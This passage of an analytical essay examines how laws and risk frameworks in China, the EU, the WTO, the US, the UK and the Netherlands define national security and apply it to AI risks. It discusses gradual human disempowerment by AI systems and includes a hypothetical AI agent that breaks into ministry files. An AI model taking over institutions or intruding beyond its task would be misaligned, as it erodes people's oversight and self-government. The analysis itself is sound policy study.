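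Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This has roughly limited the damage an ideology can do.

AI could weaken all of these dependencies by doing the work itself. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to other tasks. If AI can do nearly all mental work better than people, there may be few tasks left for them. A company that insists on close human oversight would lose business to one that does not, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. A government that got most of its taxes from AI profits would lose less by ignoring its citizens. If AI systems did the work of police and soldiers, fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders, for example during an AI-aided coup. And if AI systems could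 pass ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology might outlast the people it harmed.

All of this can happen without a plot, even if each AI system does what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists "gradual loss of control" as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. Much of its proposed remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and to make sure that people's needs are met. Those are tasks for labour and welfare ministries, so Ullman's 1995 test would exclude the problem.

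Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich, safe and well served, but they no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Ullman's first condition covers absolute disempowerment only if the final decline is fast. It doesn't cover relative disempowerment, because the quality of life that he wanted to protect might even improve.

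The claim that the loss could be "effectively irreversible" follows from the argument about dependence. People usually correct a bad government or employer by striking, boycotting, protesting or refusing to serve, and most of these work only because someone needs their labour, money or consent. Gradual disempowerment removes that need. Many brutal regimes eventually collapsed when they failed to support basic human needs, because they still depended on people to function, a weakness that a regime run on machines would not have.

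### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that although the state, the economy and culture can hold one another in check, their influence on one another can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to sway governments and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their living standards but come to depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on them. Every institution also has an incentive to replace people, so none can be relied on to fix the others.

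This shows only that the checks could fail. Governments did restrict smoking against the wishes of a rich industry, but they took a long time and did it while politicians still needed votes.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a broader objection to the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that in these scenarios technology drives society, feedback only makes the danger worse, and the public is largely passive. People have fought back in the past. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. People also react to forecasts, so a widely believed warning about disempowerment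 could help prevent it.

He also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. A "global and permanent" loss would require very different political systems to fail in the same way.

Jedlička is right that these scenarios give too little space to resistance, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss it and expect AI-equipped security forces to make protest less effective. His examples apply mainly to the early stages. A strike can succeed while the employer still needs the strikers, but that is weak evidence of what people could do once they were no longer needed. He also admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

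His own account of "lock-in" partly supports the other side. Societies can get stuck with an arrangement because of past spending, habit and the difficulty of changing everything at once, even if it was never the best one. He gives the example of railway gauges. A country with an active and angry public could get stuck in the same way with AI systems that run its public offices.

His point about differences between countries seems the more serious objection to the claim of permanence. If one large country kept people in charge and prospered, others could copy it, but Kulveit and colleagues would expect that country to fall behind its rivals. Which of these happens depends on how much efficiency a country loses by keeping people in charge, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

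### Narrowed choices

The invented loss of influence fails Ullman's first condition because twenty years is not brief, and people's daily lives may have become easier. It fits the second condition, which has no time limit, much better. By the end, ministers cannot choose to run their departments without the AI systems, and voters can do little to change what the departments do. Ullman also counted the choices of private people and groups, so the condition can apply even when AI gives the government more options but citizens fewer.

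Slow change can close off a choice. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 staff who know how to run the system by hand, and it would need 300 of them to do without AI. Each year, 10 per cent of those remaining leave and the office does not replace them. After eleven years 314 remain, and after twelve years 282. The office loses the option of going back in the twelfth year, even though fewer of these staff leave that year than in any earlier year and the service may never have got worse.

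Many things narrow choices, including trade treaties and large public debts. In the lending case, an applicant refused by one bank can try another, but if every bank bought the same model, she might be unable to borrow at all. That would narrow her choices significantly, if buying a house counts as a "policy choice", which is doubtful. Ullman's definition does not require the narrowing to be rapid, so the word "significantly" has to exclude nearly everything that does not belong, but the definition does not specify what makes a narrowing significant.

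### Three things that "severe" can mean

People who call a harm severe may mean that it is large, that it is irreversible, or that it damages something close to a core value. The four hypothetical cases combine these features differently.

| Case | How large is the harm? | Can people undo it? | Is it close to a core value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Large, since the whole country loses power | Mostly, apart from any deaths | Not in itself |
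| Break-in | Small | No, because nobody can make a copied file secret again | Only if the files concern the country's defences |
| Loss of influence | Possibly nil in money or lives, though it affects everyone | Less and less as the years pass | Yes, if self-government is a core value |
| Biased lending | Small for the country, serious for some applicants | Mostly, if the bank corrects the model and compensates people | Yes, where the state treats equal treatment as part of its political identity |

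The lending case and the loss of influence may both touch core values, but a regulator could order the bank to correct its model within months, while citizens might never regain their say in how their country is run. Someone who ranked harms only by their measurable cost could rank the lending model as worse than the loss of self-government, because the model deprives some people of a home while the AI systems in public offices save everyone taxes.

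"Drastically" most naturally refers to the size of a harm. Neither of Ullman's conditions covers permanence, which is surprising because the total damage depends on how long a harm lasts. A harm that does 2 units of damage a year for fifty years does 100 units in total, while one that does 10 units a year for three years does 30. People can also learn from a mistake if the harm is reversible, but they have to get the decision right beforehand if it is not.

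Irreversibility alone is too broad a test of security, though. A permanent loss can be trivial, as with the copied files, and every death is permanent, so a strict reading would include almost any serious accident. The test works better combined with closeness to a core value, so that a harm counts if it threatens something like self-government and people probably couldn't get it back. The loss of influence could meet that test even if it happened slowly, while a bank's biased lending usually wouldn't.

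Whether a harm is irreversible also depends on how hard it would be to undo. The benefits office could train new staff in the thirteenth year if some of the old ones were still there to teach them. After thirty years, when about 42 remained, that would be much harder. To keep the option open, a government would therefore have to act in the early years, when the AI systems were saving money and nobody had yet lost anything they would notice.

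## How laws and national strategies list core values

Scholars can leave words like "core" and "significantly" undefined, but a government that uses them to justify reading people's messages or stopping goods at a border has to define them, at least in part, or at least decide who will. China has done this by statute, the European Union's highest court and a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel have done it in rulings, and the United States has done it in a strategy paper. Britain has deliberately left "national security" undefined.

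### China's open-ended list

China's legislature passed its National Security Law on 1 July 2015. Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which certain interests are free from danger and from internal or external threats. DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), lists these interests as the national regime, sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, economic and social development, and "other major State interests". The legal portal China Justice Observer still listed the law as valid in August 2026, in *National Security Law of China (2015)*.

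DigiChina's English translation of Article 2 omits the word 相对, "relatively". The version on a Hong Kong government website keeps it, so the interests need only be "relatively free from danger". The word matters because no country is ever completely free from danger, and it brings the definition close to Baldwin's low probability of damage. The Hong Kong version also has "state power" where DigiChina has "national regime". A state can outlive its regime, so "regime" makes the present rulers sound like one of the protected values. Article 15 supports that reading because it puts the leadership of the Communist Party alongside the duty to prevent subversion.

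Article 2 also counts the capability to stay secure as part of security, whereas Baldwin would treat it as a means to security. Suppose a country cannot make its own computer chips, but nobody threatens its supply. Under the Chinese definition, the country already lacks some security, and a programme to build chip factories would count as security work.

The law then sets out the state's security tasks in nineteen articles, which cover borders and armed forces but also banking, food, energy, culture, religion, pollution, the seabed and outer space. Article 34 lets the state extend these tasks as its development requires. That article and the phrase "other major State interests" let officials add almost anything without changing the law. Article 3 gives the values a rough order, with the people's security as the purpose of security work and political security as its foundation. It has no rule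 for cases where the two conflict, such as a protest that endangers the government but not the public.

Under Articles 4 and 5, the Party leads security work and a central leading body sets the policy. The national legislature and its standing committee keep the power to declare war or a nationwide emergency, and government departments carry out security reviews of foreign investments, key technologies and other "major affairs and activities". Article 41 gives courts the job of punishing security crimes. The law also sets some limits that a court could apply. Officials must choose the crisis measure that best protects citizens' rights, and citizens may complain about unlawful acts. But the law does not let a court decide whether a threat exists, and China's Foreign Investment Law of 2019 makes the results of investment security reviews final.

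*China's National Security Law* (2015), by Human Rights in China, criticises this framework as all-encompassing, but also argues that legislation can rarely define national security exactly because the concept is so subjective and vague. If that is right, a better-drafted Article 2 would not have helped much, and who applies the definition and who can overrule them matter more.

### The EU court's threshold

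The EU's Court of Justice had to say what national security means because French and Belgian courts asked it about laws that made companies keep phone and internet records for all their users. These records included traffic and location data, which show whom people contact, when and from where. *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, the Court's October 2020 judgment, notes that such data can reveal people's habits, movements and social circles, and that keeping it may discourage them from speaking freely.

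The EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The Court of Justice of the EU has described national security as the interest in protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing acts that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially acts that directly threaten the state, its people or society. The only example the Court gives of such acts is terrorism.

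The list of values is nearly as broad as China's, since "fundamental interests of society" could cover welfare, development and much else. The judges narrowed the term by requiring a grave threat. They also separated national security from public security and the fight against serious crime, so even serious disturbances may affect only public security.

The separation matters because each aim justifies a different degree of intrusion. FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment* (2020), a page from the EU's rights agency, reproduces the ruling that sets the limits. National security is the only aim for which a government may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data. To fight serious crime, it may order them to keep such data on selected people or places, or to keep the internet addresses from which users connect. To fight crime in general, it may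 order them to keep only data on users' civil identity, such as their names.

The government can issue the most intrusive order only if it has solid grounds for believing that it faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must have a time limit, but the government can renew it if the threat persists. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists. This is a much stronger review than checking only that officials followed the right procedure.

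The court took the same position in 2022, in a case about the Irish police, when it refused to treat particularly serious crime as a threat to national security. A government in the EU therefore cannot obtain the wider powers just because a murder was especially serious.

### Essential security at the WTO

The security exception in trade law, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, lets a WTO member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns trade in arms and other military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

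Russia relied on the last of these after it restricted road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Ukraine complained, and the WTO panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) found that essential security interests are narrower than security interests. They relate to the "quintessential functions of the state", which are protecting its territory and population from external threats and maintaining law and public order at home.

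The panel let each state define its own interests within that description, because those interests depend on the state's situation and perceptions and change over time. But the state must define them in good faith. The panel gave an example of bad faith in which a government relabels ordinary trade interests as security interests to escape its promises.

The further an emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more precisely the state must spell out the interests at stake. Russia described its emergency very vaguely, partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, saying it could not disclose more. The panel still found this "minimally satisfactory", since the United Nations General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict.

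The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, but it tested those interests and their link to Russia's measures only for good faith and plausibility. It found the link plausible and left it entirely to Russia to decide whether the measures were necessary. Russia won the case.

This review can still restrain a government. In December 2022, other panels rejected the same defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no war or comparable emergency. The United States rejects such review altogether. It argued in USTR's *Third Party Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2019) that the exception is "self-judging", meaning only the state invoking it can decide whether it applies. According to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, most other members and every panel to consider the question have disagreed.

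The United States is now trying to change the rule. Its proposal, reproduced in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), is that WTO members adopt an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, which would need a three-quarters majority. The proposal calls litigation over essential security "futile", on the grounds that no ruling would persuade a government to drop a measure it considers essential. That may be true of a country at war, but a government might well drop a steel tariff if keeping it became expensive.

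Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, objects that a fully self-judging exception would protect industrial policy from challenge, and that most developing countries could not use that protection. She also notes that the United States, after losing a subsidy case, appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which it had spent seven years dismantling. A government that loses an argument about security could do the same, so WTO review is already weaker in practice than the panel's reasoning suggests.

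### The American strategy

The US National Security Strategy of 2025 states the president's policy and has no legal force of its own. It identifies five "core, vital national interests". Four are mainly about regions. The administration wants a Western Hemisphere stable enough to discourage mass migration; an open Indo-Pacific and an end to foreign damage to the American economy; a free and secure Europe that recovers its confidence; and a Middle East that no adversary dominates. The fifth is American leadership in technology, including AI.

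Voss (2025), a former National Security Council official, points out in *Inside Trump's Second-Term National Security Strategy* that the strategy claims to have a focused definition of the national interest but never gives a single one. She also finds no ranked list of threats. The dominant threat in the strategy is mass migration, which it blames for crime, strained resources, distorted labour markets and weaker social cohesion. Voss complains that the strategy does not explain how these effects endanger national security or why they matter more than threats such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

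Most of the five interests are conditions abroad that would help protect something at home. They resemble the overseas bases in Leffler's research, which officials wanted as a means to something else. The strategy comes closer to naming the underlying value when it refers to the survival and safety of the United States as an "independent, sovereign republic" whose government secures its citizens' natural rights. Wolfers would have recognised independence in that description, along with the old American idea that security is worth having because it protects liberty.

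The list also changes quickly. Three strategies in eight years, two of them from the same president, gave different answers about which values are core for Americans. Voss recalls that the 2022 strategy named China as the main challenge for the armed forces and gave top priority to outcompeting it and constraining Russia. The 2017 strategy, from the first Trump administration, acknowledged immigrants' contributions and opposed illegal immigration, while the new one aims to reduce mass migration of every kind.

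The president decides what goes into the strategy and whether something threatens it, and nobody can sue over the contents. When officials act on the strategy, they usually need authority from a statute, and courts can check whether they stayed within that authority. American judges tend to defer to the executive on the facts of a security threat.

### Britain's refusal to define the term

Successive British governments and Parliament have declined to define national security in law. MI5, the domestic security agency, says on its website that they did so to let the term adapt to changing circumstances. The government gave much the same reason for leaving a definition out of the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or undo company takeovers. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee wanted the Act to list factors for ministers to consider, but the government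 refused.

As a matter of policy, MI5 takes "national security" to mean the security and well-being of the United Kingdom as a whole, including its citizens and assets abroad and its system of government. The Security Service Act 1989 also names particular threats, including espionage, terrorism, sabotage and actions intended to undermine parliamentary democracy, but MI5's task is not limited to these.

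British courts can review security decisions, but they leave most of the judgement to ministers. The leading case, from 2001, concerned Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Muslim minister of religion from Pakistan whom the Home Secretary wanted to deport for his alleged links to militants in Kashmir. Rehman argued that conduct aimed at another country did not threaten Britain's security. The House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed because harm to other states can in turn endanger Britain. Lord Hoffmann thought "national security" clearly meant the security of the country and its people. He left it to ministers to decide what was in its interests, which he saw as a matter of judgement and policy.

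| Text or country | Values that security protects | Who decides whether they are threatened | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, National Security Law (2015) | State power or regime, sovereignty, unity, territory, welfare, development and other major interests | A central Party body sets policy, and government departments carry out reviews | None of the threat judgement under this law |
| EU, La Quadrature du Net (2020) | Essential functions of the state and fundamental interests of society | The member state, on solid grounds | Yes, of whether a serious threat exists, when the state orders blanket data retention |
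| WTO, Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) | Territory and population, and law and public order | Each state, in good faith | A panel checks the emergency, good faith and plausibility, but not necessity |
| US, National Security Strategy (2025) | Five core interests, mostly conditions in regions abroad | The president | None of the strategy, though courts can review actions under statutes |
| UK, no legal definition | No fixed list | Ministers | Yes, with wide latitude for ministers |

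### Where AI fits

The Chinese law does not mention AI, but its articles on technology are broad enough to cover it. Article 24 treats technology as an asset and calls for "indigenous, controllable" technologies in important fields. Article 25 covers online attacks, hacking and the theft of secrets, so an AI system could also count as a threat or a tool of one. Chinese officials have since written AI into more detailed rules, such as the technical standard that lists incitement against the socialist system as a risk.

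The EU judgment does not mention AI either, but it deals with a closely related practice. The French rules let the authorities use computers to search everyone's traffic data for suspicious patterns. The judges allowed this only in response to a serious threat whose existence can be reviewed, as with blanket retention. Automated analysis here is a tool that the state uses against threats, rather than the threat or the asset, and it can itself harm people's privacy.

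Article XXI was written in 1947 with nuclear material in mind, not computer chips. A government that wants to block AI chip exports could argue that the chips supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly". That argument works well for chips going to an army's data centre. For chips going to a company that makes chatbots, the government would probably have to rely on an emergency in international relations and explain its interests in some detail.

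British rules list AI among the seventeen areas of the economy in which buyers must notify the government of certain takeovers under the 2021 Act. The rule applies whether a minister wants to keep a rival from buying a valuable AI company or to stop a buyer from gaining technology it could use to do harm.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, excludes national security from the Act. The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor does the work for them. It also does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

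The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. Suppose an intelligence agency buys a system that recognises faces in crowds. While the agency uses it only to look for foreign spies, the Act's rules do not apply. If the agency lends it to the police to look for burglars, the rules apply, because the Act's preamble does not treat law enforcement and public security as exempt purposes. Whoever puts the system to the new use must then make sure that it complies. The Act also covers a system built for both purposes from the start, though this does not stop an agency from using it for national security.

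The EU AI Act's national security exemption depends on what a system is used for, not on how serious the danger is. A government that wants to keep everyone's phone records has to show a genuine threat that is present or foreseeable, but it does not have to show one to exempt an AI system from the Act. The Act does not define national security, so the government that wants to use the system is the first to decide whether the use qualifies.

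That decision may not be final. In La Quadrature du Net, the EU judges held that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a measure from EU law, and they applied EU privacy rules because the French and Belgian laws imposed duties on private companies. A court could use their distinction between national security and public security to reject a government's claim that its burglary system served national security. It would have weaker grounds for doing so if the national security purpose was real but trivial, because the Act's text sets no threshold of seriousness. The European Convention on Human Rights would still protect people in that case, though its rules were not written for AI and are much less specific.

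The argument for the exemption is reasonable, but it supports different rules for intelligence agencies, with secret inspections if necessary, and doesn't justify having no EU rules at all. The treaties leave national security to the member states, and the EU's legislators could not easily have taken over that power. An intelligence agency also cannot publish details of its systems the way a bank can.

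### The four cases under Chinese and EU law

Suppose a government claims that national security is at stake after each of the four invented cases. In China, officials ask whether the event falls within the state's security tasks. In an EU country, the government wants phone companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for six months, and a court has to review the order.

The blackout probably qualifies as a security threat in both China and the EU. The Chinese law covers energy supplies, major infrastructure and online attacks, so officials could rely on any of the three. In the EU, cutting off a whole country's electricity in winter threatens the population directly and could seriously disrupt the country's economic structures. But the court would consider future danger as well as the damage already done. If the police had caught a lone attacker and engineers had fixed the vulnerability,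 the government would struggle to justify keeping six months of records on everybody.

Chinese and EU law would probably treat the break-in differently. Article 25 of the Chinese law covers hacking and the theft of secrets with no minimum amount of damage, so officials could treat the intrusion as a security matter at once. An EU court would probably not, because one agent that copied files about public contracts has not come close to destabilising the structures of the state. The ministries could still call the police, repair their systems and claim compensation. The court might decide differently if the files exposed the country's defences, or if evidence showed that many agents were getting into many ministries.

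The loss of influence fits only part of the EU definition. It affects constitutional and political structures, which the definition explicitly protects. But it fits badly as a threat, because the harm comes from thousands of lawful and popular decisions, and it is hard to say when it became serious. Phone records would not help, and the government would be asking the court for powers against a process that its own departments had been carrying out.

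China's list does not include voters' control over institutions in the same way. Article 15 describes the people as masters of their own affairs, but under Party leadership. If AI systems took over government offices and the Party kept control of them, officials might see no danger to security. If the Party's own leaders began to lose control of those systems, that would threaten the first interest listed in Article 2. So the same gradual change might not become a security matter in China until it weakened the rulers' power, even if citizens had already lost theirs.

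The lending case would fail in the EU court because one bank's model does not destabilise a country. Discrimination by a bank may break the law, and the AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but neither makes the case a matter of national security. Even if rejected applicants rioted, the judges would probably treat the riots as a matter of public security instead. Chinese officials would have more discretion. Article 26 calls for equality between ethnic groups, and Article 29 calls for the state to prevent and resolve "social contradictions". Officials could decide whether to treat the lending model as a security problem based on whether they expected it to cause unrest.

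These results differ far more than the lists of values do. Both texts protect the state, its institutions and the welfare of society. The Chinese law assigns tasks to officials, so a broad definition simply gives them more to do. The EU judges were deciding when a state may intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, so they had reason to set a high threshold and make the government prove it had been met.

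The comparison is also slightly unfair to the Chinese law. Putting lending on the list does not automatically allow officials to keep everyone's phone records, since Article 83 limits exceptional measures to real needs. Unlike EU law, though, the Chinese law does not require the government to convince an independent body of those needs.

### Closed and open lists

In 1947, the delegates drafting Article XXI argued about how long to make its list. A Dutch delegate said he found the phrase "essential security interests" hard to understand and feared it would create a very big loophole. Because several peace treaties were still unsigned, he said, his country might claim an emergency and protect its farmers to store as much food as possible. The American delegate agreed about the danger, saying that an exception for any measure relating to security interests "would permit anything under the sun"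 and that countries would use it for commercial ends. But the delegate also said the exception could not be too tight, because governments sometimes need such measures.

The GATT's security exception gives states some latitude in deciding which interests are essential, but it lists the circumstances in which they can invoke them. The 2019 WTO panel relied on the drafting history when it rejected Russia's claim to be the only judge of whether the exception applied. The present American position would remove most of the limit that the American delegate defended during the drafting.

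A closed list lets people plan. If takeovers need approval only in seventeen named areas, a company can check before signing a contract whether it will have to wait. A closed list also limits officials' power, because an official who wants to use security powers against a critic has to find an item that covers criticism. Vague wording weakens that protection. "Other major State interests" would cover almost any critic, and "social contradictions" might too.

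The British government's case for flexibility is strongest on the point that nobody can foresee every threat, which favors an open list. A list drawn up in 2015 would probably not have included an AI agent that breaks into a ministry while collecting figures. Legislators can add new items, but that takes time, and in the meantime a hostile buyer or attacker can read the list and work around it.

Britain's takeover law shows that a government can give most companies a clear rule and still keep the power to act on unexpected risks. Buyers must notify the government of deals in the seventeen listed areas, but ministers can also examine a deal in any other area if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. The few companies whose deals ministers examine unexpectedly are worse off, but they can go to court.

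An open list is also much less dangerous when someone independent can check how officials use it. Britain and China both leave the term open. A British minister who blocked a takeover to punish a political opponent would risk losing in court, if the opponent could prove it. That would be hard, because much of the evidence is secret and judges usually defer to MI5 about threats, but having to give reasons to a judge probably discourages the worst abuses.

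The argument about unforeseen threats supports an open list of threats much more than an open list of values. The AI agent in the ministry is a new threat, but the confidentiality of government files, the electricity supply, equal treatment and self-government are not new values. A legislature could therefore close the list of values and leave the list of threats open, as long as someone outside the government reviewed the evidence for each threat. The law would then cover many unforeseen harms from AI without letting officials add new interests of their own to the list of values.

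A closed list of values risks leaving something out. The WTO panel's description of a state's quintessential functions covers territory, population and public order, which seems complete for a dispute about freight. But a country could lose nearly all democratic control over its institutions to AI systems while keeping all three.

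## How core values become measurable thresholds

An official with an agreed list of core values still has to decide how much damage to them counts as a security risk. Sixty deaths in a winter blackout and a single death in a car crash both damage a core value, but no government treats every crash as a security matter. Governments that want consistent answers turn values into scores. They choose a value, pick something observable to stand for it, divide the possible damage into bands, estimate how likely it is, and combine the band with the likelihood. Each step involves a judgement about what matters.

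### The Dutch scale

The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of seven Dutch institutions including the public health institute and both intelligence services, wrote the country's national risk assessment, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). The assessment remains part of the framework for security policy across all ministries, according to the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026).

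The analysts start from six national security interests: territorial security, physical security, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. They define most of these as something that continues undisturbed, such as the working of an efficient economy, which makes them acquired values in Wolfers's sense.

Nobody can observe physical security directly, so analysts need indicators. *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the scoring guide of the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, measures physical security by deaths, serious injuries and chronic illness, and a lack of basic necessities such as warmth, water and urgent medical care. It uses eighteen such criteria across the six interests.

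The choice of indicator determines whose harm is counted. The death toll, for example, includes residents of the Kingdom who die abroad and people who die later because hospitals were overloaded, but not a foreign tourist who freezes to death in an Amsterdam hotel.

The analysts then grade damage in bands from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), and likelihood on a separate scale, also from A to E.

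| Class | Deaths | Costs over five years | Likelihood within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 10 | Under €50 million | Under 0.05% |
| B | 10 to 100 | €50 million to €500 million | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| C | 100 to 1,000 | €500 million to €5 billion | 0.5% to 5% |
| D | 1,000 to 10,000 | €5 billion to €50 billion | 5% to 50% |
| E | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion | 50% to 100% |

If an event does damage of class C or higher to any one of the six interests, the Dutch analysts call it social disruption and treat it as a matter of national security.

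Most of the bands for deaths and costs are ten times as wide as the one below. Wide bands suit rough estimates, because experts who disagree about whether a flood would kill 300 people or 600 can still agree on a score of C. But wide bands also hide large differences. A dike that cut expected deaths from 900 to 150 would leave the score unchanged, while one that cut them from 101 to 99 would lower it.

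The table also implies an exchange rate between deaths and money. The border between B and C is 100 deaths or €500 million, and the border between C and D is 1,000 deaths or €5 billion. At every border, one death corresponds to €5 million. The analysts may not have meant this as a price for a life, but anyone who uses the scale to compare a deadly event with an expensive one is applying that rate.

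Damage to 2 per cent of the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area, scores C if nature needs more than a year to repair it, while sixty deaths score only B. Few Dutch voters would probably rank the damage above the deaths, but the scores come from separate tables, so nobody has to compare them.

To estimate likelihood, the analysts wrote more than sixty scenarios and asked experts to assess them in early 2022. Experts can calculate a percentage for floods from past events. For deliberate acts, they can instead judge how conceivable the scenario is and whether there are concrete signs that someone is preparing it.

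The last step is to combine impact and likelihood. The Dutch analysts plot the scenarios on a diagram with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other, then identify the most likely scenarios, the most damaging ones, and those that are high on both. A flood from the sea and a new pandemic would do the most damage. A blackout is among the scenarios they single out as high on both. The analysts leave the government to decide which of the three groups should guide policy.

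The assessment's list of threat categories has no separate entry for AI. Its cyber section covers disruption of the internet, disruption of computer systems that control physical equipment, and cybercrime. An AI-assisted attack on the grid would fit there or under threats to vital infrastructure, and would score the same as any other attack with the same results. This approach is sensible for rating damage but works less well for likelihood, because the experts made their estimates in early 2022 and could not account for what AI models can do now.

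### Grading institutions and intrusions

The Dutch scale also covers values that have no natural unit of measurement. For the democratic legal order, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid lists five things that an event can impair: political representation, public administration, the system of public order, independent courts, and constitutional rights. Analysts count how many are lastingly impaired, judge whether the impairment is limited or considerable, and raise the score by one class if limited impairment lasts more than half a year.

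A coup that considerably impaired all five would score E even if nobody died. The hypothetical loss of influence is harder to grade. If AI systems had done limited but lasting damage to representation and administration, the two impairments would score A, raised to B because they last. The score would rise to C if the courts also suffered limited damage, or if the damage to representation were judged considerable. One sign of considerable damage is that huge numbers of voters stop taking part in elections. That sign would be absent if people kept voting but their votes no longer changed much.

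Time is a bigger obstacle, because the assessment covers the next five years and the loss of influence takes twenty. The analysts do recognise "slumbering" threats, which build up over ten to twenty years, often to a tipping point after which the harm is very hard to reverse. But they describe these threats without scoring them, so the loss of influence would not appear on the diagram beside the floods.

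The rules for digital intrusions are relevant to the dispute over whether a threat needs an enemy. Unwanted access to a central government body scores B, whatever the intruder does with it. The score rises by one class if the intruder has an ideological or political motive, and by another class if the intrusion affects a large share of such bodies. It falls by one class if the victim has some control over how long the access lasts.

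In the hypothetical break-in, the agent had no political motive and the ministries could shut it out, so the intrusion scores A. A foreign spy who got in the same way would score B. The Dutch analysts therefore accept that an intrusion can count as a security risk without an enemy, but they treat it as more serious when there is one.

### The British register

Britain's National Risk Register, which the Cabinet Office last reissued in full in January 2025, follows similar steps. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and score its impact from 1 to 5. The bands for deaths are 1 to 8, 9 to 40, 41 to 200, 201 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. The bands for economic cost are millions of pounds, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, billions, and tens of billions. Likelihood also has five bands, divided at 0.2, 1, 5 and 25 per cent. Officials look two years ahead for malicious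 acts and five for accidents and natural events.

The British bands for deaths are narrower than the Dutch ones, each about five times the one before. Sixty deaths fall in the third of the five British bands but the second of the five Dutch ones. The highest British band starts above a thousand deaths, and the highest Dutch band above ten thousand. Population cannot explain the difference, since Britain has nearly four times as many people.

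The British register covers acute risks, discrete events that might require an emergency response. Officials treat AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, the community or national security. They analyse chronic risks separately and do not place them on the register's matrix. They do score cyber attacks on infrastructure, so the matrix covers the invented blackout but not the loss of influence, as in the Netherlands.

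A twenty-year change in who makes decisions has no score in the matrix because emergency planners need to know how many hospital beds or generators to have ready, and such a change requires neither. But a minister who looks only at the matrix could easily conclude that a risk without a score is small.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American security agencies often use a formula instead of a diagram. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security from a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, adopts it as a working model:

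Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm, and vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let a threat succeed. Multiplying the two gives the chance of damage, as in the earlier grid example. Consequence covers the harm that follows, including its size, which Baldwin's definition of security leaves out.

The formula helps people see where they can intervene. Vaccination made polio far less dangerous by reducing both people's vulnerability and the spread of the virus, although the virus still exists. During the Cold War, hotlines made governments less vulnerable to misreading each other. In the blackout example, a government could deter attackers, repair weak control systems or stock up on generators, and each step would lower the risk under the formula.

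The Federation of American Scientists warns that this is a heuristic, not a literal equation, partly because the three factors are not independent. For example, attackers adapt to defences, and the consequences of one attack can change what people do next.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that AI models will become very good at hacking over the next few years. If they do, more people will attack the grid, more attacks will succeed, and each successful attack will do more damage.

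| | Chance of attack | Chance that an attack succeeds | Damage | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models become very good at hacking | 50% | 80% | 1,000 | 400 |
| They do not | 10% | 20% | 200 | 4 |
| Average of the two rows | 30% | 50% | 600 | 202 |

The true expected damage is 202, the average of 400 and 4. An analyst who estimated each factor separately and multiplied the averages would get 0.30 × 0.50 × 600 = 90, which is too low because all three factors rise together. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to affect all three at once, so multiplying their averages is likely to understate the risk.

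Because the factors are multiplied, the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. Nobody has hostile intentions in the loss of influence, so an analyst who took "threat" to mean an enemy would enter zero, and the risk would come out as zero however much self-government the country lost. The risk could also come out as zero if the analyst counted only deaths and financial losses as consequences, because the loss of influence might cause neither. The think tank's definition of consequence is wider and includes long-term institutional damage, but someone still has to put a number on that damage before multiplying.

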